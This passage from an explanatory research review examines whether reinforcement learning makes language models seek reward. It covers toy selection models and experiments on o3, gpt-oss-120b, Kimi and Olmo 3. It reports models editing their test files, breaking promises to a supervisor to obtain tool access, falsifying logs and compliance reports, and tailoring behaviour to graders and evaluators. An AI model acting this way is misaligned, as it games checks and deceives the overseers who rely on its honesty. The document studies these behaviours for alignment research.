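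$$2 \times \frac{1 + 0.1\,(N-1)}{1 + 0.01\,(N-1)}$$

| Tasks | Total rise in log-odds | Final share from 1% | Final share from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 6.0 | 81% | 4% |
| 100 | 11.0 | 99.8% | 85% |

Reasoning about the grader that starts in 1% of outputs needs 18 tasks to reach half of them, and reasoning that starts in 0.01% needs 68. If ordinary skills transferred as well as reasoning about the grader, the fraction would always equal 1 and adding tasks would make no difference.

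Meinke found a similar pattern in his model. When he made reward-seeking rarer at the start, it could still take over if he added enough environments. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, so dividing the starting probability by a given factor multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly fixed factor.

He then simulated environments that differed from one another, representing each as a point in an abstract space. Learning transferred more between nearby environments. He also varied the starting skills, learning speeds and initial tendency to seek reward. More varied training still favored reward-seeking in these simulations, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than ordinary skills.

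Meinke acknowledges that several of his assumptions are strong and unrealistic. For example, he assumes that effects from different environments simply add up, that the model either seeks reward in an attempt or does not, and that ordinary practice does not improve the score of reward-seeking attempts. In reality, a model that is better at programming will also write better programs when it is thinking about its grader. Meinke expects that including this effect would make reward-seeking even easier to reach.

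The toy model also doesn't specify what a reward-seeker believes. When a commenter asked about this, Meinke replied that a reward-seeker might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number is stored in some part of the computer's memory. He only wanted to distinguish all such reasoning from simply taking actions that earn high reward.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

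Meinke's model assumes particular training pressures, while the Price equation gives the total effect of an update without identifying the pressures behind it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues including Meinke, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures in actual training.

The decomposition is meant to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and how much each training pressure contributes. Two runs could show the same increase in reasoning about graders for different reasons. The reasoning might earn more reward on the tasks where it appears in one run, and spread from different tasks in the other. A developer who wanted to stop the increase would need a different change in each case. The researchers report that they verified the decomposition across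 several training pipelines and models.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Meinke's toy model makes the same prediction about variety, but the fixed-compute version is more relevant to developers, who have to divide a limited budget among their tasks. With more tasks, the model gets less practice on each, so its ordinary skills improve more slowly and the score gap can last longer. The model also gets less practice reasoning about reward on each task, but this habit suffers less if what it learns on one task carries over to the others.

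A successful test of the decomposition supports its account of how traits change, but does not show how large this effect will be in a particular training run. The size depends on whether reasoning about the grader improves scores on the developer's tasks, and on how well that reasoning transfers between tasks.

### Scoring well without thinking about reward

The boat-racing agent showed that a policy can earn high reward without any concept of reward. Meinke gives the extreme case of a policy that memorizes a good action for every training environment. It would get a perfect score without reasoning about graders, so even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker. Such a policy would be hard to learn if the tasks were numerous and varied, but ordinary skills can also be general. As a commenter pointed out, arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

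A developer may also penalize reasoning about reward for the extra text it takes up. Suppose the penalty is 0.03. When the score gap is 0.2, the reasoning still raises the net reward by 0.17. Once practice has reduced the gap to 0.02, the reasoning lowers the net reward by 0.01 per attempt, and training begins to remove it. In the example with replicator dynamics, its share would fall from 50% to 1% over about 460 steps. Meinke claims that reward-seeking is always competitive, but explicitly excludes penalties of this kind. The claim also assumes that the model is intelligent enough to work out what the grader rewards, and that the grader's preferences can be inferred.

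One of Meinke's commenters argued that efficiency could count either for or against reward-seeking. A single general habit of reasoning about reward might be easier to learn than a separate skill for every task. But if that reasoning only works by drawing on those separate skills, the model would do better to keep improving them and skip the reasoning.

Even without a deduction, training might remove the written reasoning but leave the behavior. A model that has often reasoned about whether tests check for empty inputs could start handling empty inputs without writing that reasoning out. It would earn the same reward with less text, and a reader could no longer tell from its outputs whether it was trying to satisfy the grader.

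### Other motives that earn the same reward

Turner pointed out to Christiano that training equally favors everything that always accompanies reward, including different motives that lead a model to write the same program.

Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as one kind of fitness-seeking, in which a model tries to bring about whatever would cause training or developers to select it, whether that is high reward or deployment. Redwood Research sees no special reason to expect reward-seekers rather than other fitness-seekers, and considers it far from certain that training will produce either. A model with good motives may also earn nearly the highest possible reward, particularly if developers use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits a behavior such as exploiting a flawed test. The model can then exploit the test because it is following instructions.

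When several motives earn the same reward, their starting frequencies can decide which one prevails. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a policy that chooses among a few options, each with its own adjustable number $\theta_i$. The probability $\pi_i$ of each option is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. On average, a policy-gradient step changes these numbers by

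$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Two equally rewarded options have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger push because the model samples it more often. Geodesic proves that its lead over the other keeps growing, at least when the steps are small enough to treat as continuous.

Suppose that in 10% of its attempts a model completes a task because it wants to help, in 5% it completes the task because it wants reward, and in the other 85% it fails. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Under Geodesic's equation, by the time failures drop to 1%, the model wants to help in about 95% of its attempts and wants reward in about 4%. The initial ratio of two to one has become more than twenty to one, although success earned the same reward under either motive. If the starting percentages had been swapped, the model would have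 ended up wanting reward in about 95% of its attempts.

The replicator rule instead multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at two to one and the final shares would be 66% and 33%. Whether an early lead grows therefore depends on how real networks respond to updates, which neither calculation shows.

Chance also affects which option training favors. Geodesic simulated training that, like real training, updates on a limited number of samples. Even when two equally rewarded options started with the same probability, runs often ended with one of them dominant, depending on which the policy happened to sample early. The arithmetic runs by Soubki and colleagues may show something similar, since runs with equally accurate suggestions had different outcomes.

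Starting with good behavior protects a model less when a worse behavior earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and a hack always works. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. If reasoning about reward keeps scoring higher, the same could happen to a model that starts with better motives.

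Geodesic also simulated two motives that lead to identical behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Training scores were the same whichever motive was becoming dominant, so a developer watching only the scores could not have told which one it was.

### What researchers have tested

The best-tested parts of this account concern how traits spread once a model shows them. Soubki and colleagues measured selection accurately in two small models, and the studies of GRPO and Trait Selection Decomposition tested their mathematics against training runs. Geodesic cautions that its own toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. It cites work by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built models with a known mixture of behaviors and found that reinforcement learning could change the mixture much as the toy models predict. Because the researchers put those behaviors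 in deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such mixtures arise in ordinary training.

The assumptions specific to reward-seeking need different tests. Meinke proposes fine-tuning a model to reason about reward fairly often, then training it on tasks where this reasoning raises the score by a known amount. Researchers could check whether the reasoning spreads faster when it raises the score more, and whether it transfers to new tasks better than ordinary skills do. They could then train on several tasks at once to see whether the reasoning can become dominant from a lower starting frequency. Meinke considers such experiments more promising than analyzing existing training runs, where it would be hard to isolate any one assumption.

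Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward in practice. Højmark and colleagues found that reward seeking increased over one training run of OpenAI's o3, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find an increase in the open model Olmo 3.

Even if the mathematics is right, it may not show developers which intervention will work. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) gives the example of inoculation prompting, which developers use to teach a model to associate exploiting a test with following instructions. The prompting might instead strengthen reward-seeking and confine it to situations that resemble the training environment.

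Puria has similar doubts about removing general information about graders from a model's training text. Removing it should make reasoning about the grader rarer at the start, which would slow its spread in every calculation above. But a model that can tell when a person is judging its work might follow only automated graders to the letter. If it knew less about automated graders, training might instead reinforce a broader habit of following all instructions literally, including requests from people. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but thinks researchers know too little about models' motives to rule it out in advance.

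## Experiments on whether models act on beliefs about their grader

The mathematics of selection describes how reasoning about a grader could spread during training. A real model's scores cannot show whether this has happened, so finding out requires experiments.

### Why high scores do not help

Whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, a competent reward-seeker and a model that simply does what its developers intended will do the same work. By Bayes' rule,

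$$\frac{P(\text{seeker} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{intended})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{seeker})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{intended})}$$

If both kinds of model would earn the same score, the last factor is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds. But if the grader has flaws that only a reward-seeker would exploit, an unusually high score is slight evidence for reward-seeking.

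Developers could correct the CoinRun agent by moving the coin during training, because an agent that only ran right would then lose reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that this fix may fail against a reward-seeker, which would figure out what the new grader scores highly and earn full reward again. Alignment evaluations have a similar weakness, since a model that recognizes one can give the answer it expects the evaluator to favor.

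Since a model's written reasoning can also mislead, Højmark and colleagues change its beliefs about the grader and see whether it acts differently. Suppose that a model can build a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a comprehension, a compact one-line form. Models with different motives would respond as follows:

| What the model believes | Model that serves users | Reward-seeker | Model with a fixed habit |
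|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and users both prefer comprehensions | Comprehension | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Loop | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Comprehension | Loop | Comprehension |

The top row resembles ordinary training, where all three models look alike. Comparing the other two rows separates them.

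### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which means training it on invented documents, as Marks and colleagues had. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simplest, but a capable model might recognize this as a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so a reward-seeker can pass such a test by seeking reward. The researchers also wanted to use false and often implausible claims, which a model might not believe if it read them in a prompt.

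Early versions of the experiment changed beliefs about one party at a time, which gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model that aimed to serve users could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The final method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, gives the grader and users conflicting preferences. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy trains on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. Half the documents are about the grader and half are about users, with nearly equal amounts of text for each, so that neither has more influence merely by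 taking up more of the training data.

Both copies then write code for the same tasks. Take one feature $f$, such as comprehensions. Let $p_G$ be the share of programs with this feature from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $p_D$ the share from the copy that believes the other party does. The grader gap is

$$p_G - p_D$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party. If comprehensions appear in 80% of programs when the grader favors them and in 30% when users favor them, the gap is 50 percentage points.

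A gap in percentage points can hide a strong effect. A feature already present in 95% of programs has only 5 points left to rise, for instance. The researchers therefore also calculate the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log \frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \log \frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

To keep this finite when every program has the feature or none does, they add one imaginary program with it and one without.

A simple model shows what the subtraction removes. Let $b$ be the original log-odds of the feature, $c$ any shift that both sets of documents cause, $g$ the pull of the grader's preference and $d$ the pull of the other party's. If these influences add up, then

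$$\Delta_f = (b + c + g - d) - (b + c - g + d) = 2(g - d)$$

The model's original habits and the shared effects of the documents cancel out in the gap. The gap is only a relative measure, so a gap of zero could mean the model ignores both parties or follows both equally. It also gives no information about parties outside the comparison. Højmark and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, might influence a model more than the grader does.

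### Testing the method on models with known motives

To check that the method finds the right party, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. One learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They included EU law as a fourth party, which they expected to matter little to a model writing code. They also tested two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail.

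On short Python tasks, each model favored the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing model favored the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, nearly all the results were as expected, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the user-pleasing model had learned its intended motive least well. Training had still moved it toward users, so the method detected the direction of the change. However, these models had received only modest supervised fine-tuning, and a motive that developed over a long reinforcement learning run might be harder or easier to detect.

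Redwood Research supplied a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems, and both had learned to edit the files containing their tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how often the models wrote comprehensions in short Python tasks:

| Model | Average grader gap before training to hack | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
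| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Each figure is an average over comparisons of the grader with users, leadership and EU law. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them would not by itself explain why the models adopted the grader's preference in loops. The training apparently also taught gpt-oss-120b a broader tendency to do what it believed graders rewarded.

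The smaller rise in Kimi is consistent with Redwood's impression that Kimi took longer to start seeking reward and reasoned about it less explicitly. The documents also fitted Kimi poorly because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from another company has less reason to obey. Across the other features and coding tasks, the models that had learned to hack generally favored the grader more than the originals did, although Kimi's results on one set of tasks were weak or reversed.

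### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

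The average gap between the grader and every other party grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps among the other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document about anyone's preferences, those gaps should have grown too.

The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on exercises where the model worked as an agent. The model may have sought reward less in those exercises, or it may have failed to recall what it had read. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but found that neither adequately explained the rise.

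For every pairing with the grader, the researchers calculated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had increased. This probability accounts for the limited number of programs sampled, but not for variation between reinforcement learning runs, because all four checkpoints came from one run. Variation between fine-tuning runs is probably small. In an earlier version of the method, five runs on overlapping samples of documents produced comprehension rates between 82% and 86%.

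### Promises that depend on the grader

Choosing between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models in situations where honesty conflicted with finishing a task. In one test, a model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool and can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers counted how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

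One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The rates of broken promises were:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
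| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The late model sometimes recalled what both parties wanted and then chose what the grader preferred. A second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a compliance report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

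At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises to well below the rate before the model had read any of them. This looks puzzling, because one might expect a grader that rewards completing the task to increase broken promises. In both sets, someone with authority demands honesty, and the researchers suspect that the documents made the model more honest by drawing its attention to honesty and promises in general.

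In the simple model above, this general effect is $c$, which cancels out of the gap. The documents that favored completion left the late checkpoint's rate near its original level. If that level was 87%, the two rates imply that the documents moved the log-odds of breaking a promise by about −2.1 overall, and that the grader's preference moved them by 2.1 in the direction the grader favored. The two effects offset each other when the grader rewarded completion. At the early checkpoint, the grader's preference moved the log-odds by only 0.37, too little to offset a sizable general push toward honesty.

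The late checkpoint was therefore already breaking most of its promises before it was trained on the documents, and believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make it break more. The opposite belief made it keep most of them. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training a copy on documents about honesty that mention no one's preferences. If the explanation is right, that copy should also break fewer promises.

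### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

The o3 checkpoints are not public, so other researchers cannot rerun the experiment on them. During an AI safety training course, vigji tried to replicate it using public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning. vigji found no such effect and announced the result in December 2026.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

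| | o3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI reasoning model | Open model with documented training |
| Comparison | Four checkpoints within one reinforcement learning run | Before and after reinforcement learning |
| How the researchers added beliefs | Changed all the model's weights | Trained small adapters |
| Result | Grader gap rose | No replication of the rise |

The adapters alone are an unlikely explanation, because Højmark and colleagues also used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps. A difference in training is more plausible. Under the selection account, reward-seeking should grow only where it raises the score, and grow more when tasks are varied and training is long. A smaller or narrower training run might not increase it.

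Other work suggests that more training changes Olmo's awareness of its circumstances. Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, on the same data. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026), citing work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the 32-billion-parameter version roughly doubled how often it mentioned being evaluated. Such mentions had also jumped sharply during the first thousand steps of supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. If the model learned to think about evaluators mainly from supervised examples, comparing checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning would miss that stage. The contrastive test on Olmo 3.1 would show whether the extra weeks matter.

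How much a null result means also depends on how large an effect the test could have detected. Comparing gaps at two checkpoints requires four rates. With 300 programs behind each rate and rates near 50%, the change in the gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.058$$

or about 6 points. A test of this size would almost certainly detect a rise like the one in broken promises, from 16 points to 78. It would detect a rise like Kimi's, from 2 to 15, only about 61% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 programs per rate the chance falls to about 25%, and with 1,000 it rises to 98%.

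Even with a large sample, a test is uninformative if the model never absorbs the beliefs or does not recall them while coding. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup. One could check the setup by training a version of Olmo to please graders and seeing whether the same documents reveal this. Even so, the Olmo result is a reason to doubt Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least if the statement applies to every model trained this way.

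### What o3 wrote about oversight

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) is a separate study of what o3 wrote during the same part of its training. It defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story that a task presents. For example, a model asked to file a mining report is metagaming if it reasons about whether a hidden program will score the report. The model can be metagaming without concluding whether it is in training or in a test, and it may be wrong about what the program rewards.

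Metagaming became more common over the run, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, which includes a statement that the model is taking an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The model did not learn this by practicing in alignment environments, because the run contained none.

Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. When the model had a reason to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did affect the increase. In one environment, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about evaluation increased during training, but not when the prompt instead specified that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

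The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. OpenAI found these uses only through extensive manual review, and a search for "grader" would have missed them.

Behavior did not always get worse as metagaming increased. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended near where it began. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in the training environments during this period. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can therefore change separately during training, as Meinke's distinction between them implies.

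These findings support the rise in the grader gap, but they come from the same o3 run, so they do not show that other runs would have the same result. Models' written reasoning and their actions can also differ. In tests designed to tempt a model toward its grader, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so counting only written reasoning would have missed some of these actions.

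Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the questions where a high score would block deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On log falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell whether the model became honest about logs for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

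Early readers of o3's reasoning tended to dismiss it as the work of a model that just wanted reward on the current episode. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined o3 thinks that nobody can yet tell what the model wanted, and calls this the biggest remaining question. A model that values a grader's approval for its own sake could write much the same reasoning as one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. The researcher does consider it settled that safety training did not completely undo the reasoning.

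The distinction matters for whether further training can correct a model. The first problem in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by the team behind the contrastive experiments, is whether reward-seekers are harder to align. The strongest reason to think they are applies to a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve a different goal later. Such a model could learn to satisfy each new grader while keeping that goal.

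Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies from public traffic. In both samples, OpenAI could count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

Researchers can look for unwritten thoughts about a grader in a model's activations. Højmark and colleagues summarize several such findings from the system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic publishes with its Claude models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated in writing about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to match. A monitor on the model's activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

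Anthropic used linear probes to show that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from ones that were harder to hack. This distinction strengthened during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

The steering result is the most informative of these because it links an internal representation to the model's behavior, and it does so without implanting beliefs in the model. If the model used thoughts about the grader to earn reward, weakening those thoughts should lower its reward. Steering could also lower reward by damaging the model's work in general, so the result needs a comparison with steering along random directions. Yeung and Ramaswamy made that comparison with their Countdown model. The 5% figure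 shows that the model represented a grader, but not that this affected its answers.

### A model trained to seek reward

Developers who suspect that a model is seeking reward would want to know how it behaves when nobody is grading it. Meinke expects a competent reward-seeker to misbehave once it predicts that no grader is present. But when Anthropic trained a model to seek reward in 2026, the model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader.

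This is a counterexample to the strongest form of Meinke's prediction. A desire for reward cannot guide a model that sees no way to earn any. The model's behavior may then depend on its other dispositions, such as the helpful manner it learned as an assistant. Alternatively, the model might have imagined a grader that rewards good behavior. The two explanations predict different behavior if the model becomes confident that nobody will check its work.

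An auditor who talked to the model only in settings without an obvious grader could wrongly conclude that it was aligned. The contrastive method avoids this problem by comparing the model's behavior under different beliefs about the grader. But Anthropic produced the motive on purpose, so this model is not evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it.

### Turner's test for a reward optimizer

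Turner predicts that ordinary training does not spontaneously produce reward optimizers, and he has published a test that would count against this prediction. A model would have to choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. This preference would have to arise from standard training, and the model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

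In the broken-promise experiment, the late o3 checkpoint's rates exceed the 70% threshold, but both could have explanations other than the pursuit of reward. When the checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded completion, it broke its promise 87% of the time, but doing so let it finish the task as well as earn the reward it expected. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and gave up the tool it needed. This is closer to Turner's choice, but the early checkpoint did the same 76% of the time, and a perfectly honest model would always do so.

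A small test gives a better example of Turner's choice. A user asks for an odd number, but the prompt includes a note that the grader rewards even ones. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. Across tests designed to tempt models in this way, however, the o3 checkpoints sided with the grader only 39–42% of the time. Their preference for the grader could be stronger than this suggests, since a model that suspects a trap may side with the user.

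| Result | Over 70% choose reward without the task? | From standard training? | Tries to influence the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, coding style | Not tested, since either style completes the task | The rise is, but the beliefs came from documents | No |
| o3, broken promises | Not tested cleanly | The rise is, but the beliefs came from documents | No |
| o3, tests with a tempting grader | No, 39–42% | Largely, though the prompts were unusual | Some models searched for and read the grader |
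| gpt-oss-120b after learning to hack | Not tested by the style tasks | No, Redwood trained it to study reward hacking | It edited test files during training |
| Anthropic's trained reward-seeker | It was trained toward this kind of motive | No | Not needed for the result above |

Reading a grading script helps a model predict its reward but doesn't change the reward. Editing a test file comes closer to changing it, although Turner might count that as gaming the specification if the tests are part of the task. One commenter on Turner's essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward even if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts. They also think current evidence is against models being pure reward optimizers but supports the view that models partly seek whatever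 training selects for.

The o3 results weaken the idea that ordinary training leaves a model indifferent to its grader. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more, even though the researchers gave every checkpoint matching documents. The increase must therefore have come from the training between checkpoints, or from an unidentified difference in how the checkpoints used the documents. Whether it counts as spontaneous in Turner's sense depends on what o3's pretraining data contained about reward.

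The documents supplied the beliefs the models acted on. No o3 checkpoint had observed a grader rewarding single quotation marks, yet one wrote that it knew from "training details" that graders favored them, and used them throughout its program. The claim was false, and the model had no record of its rewards to check it against. The experiment therefore measured how strongly o3 would follow a belief about its grader once it had one. Predicting what the same checkpoint would do without the documents would also require knowing what it already believed its grader rewarded.
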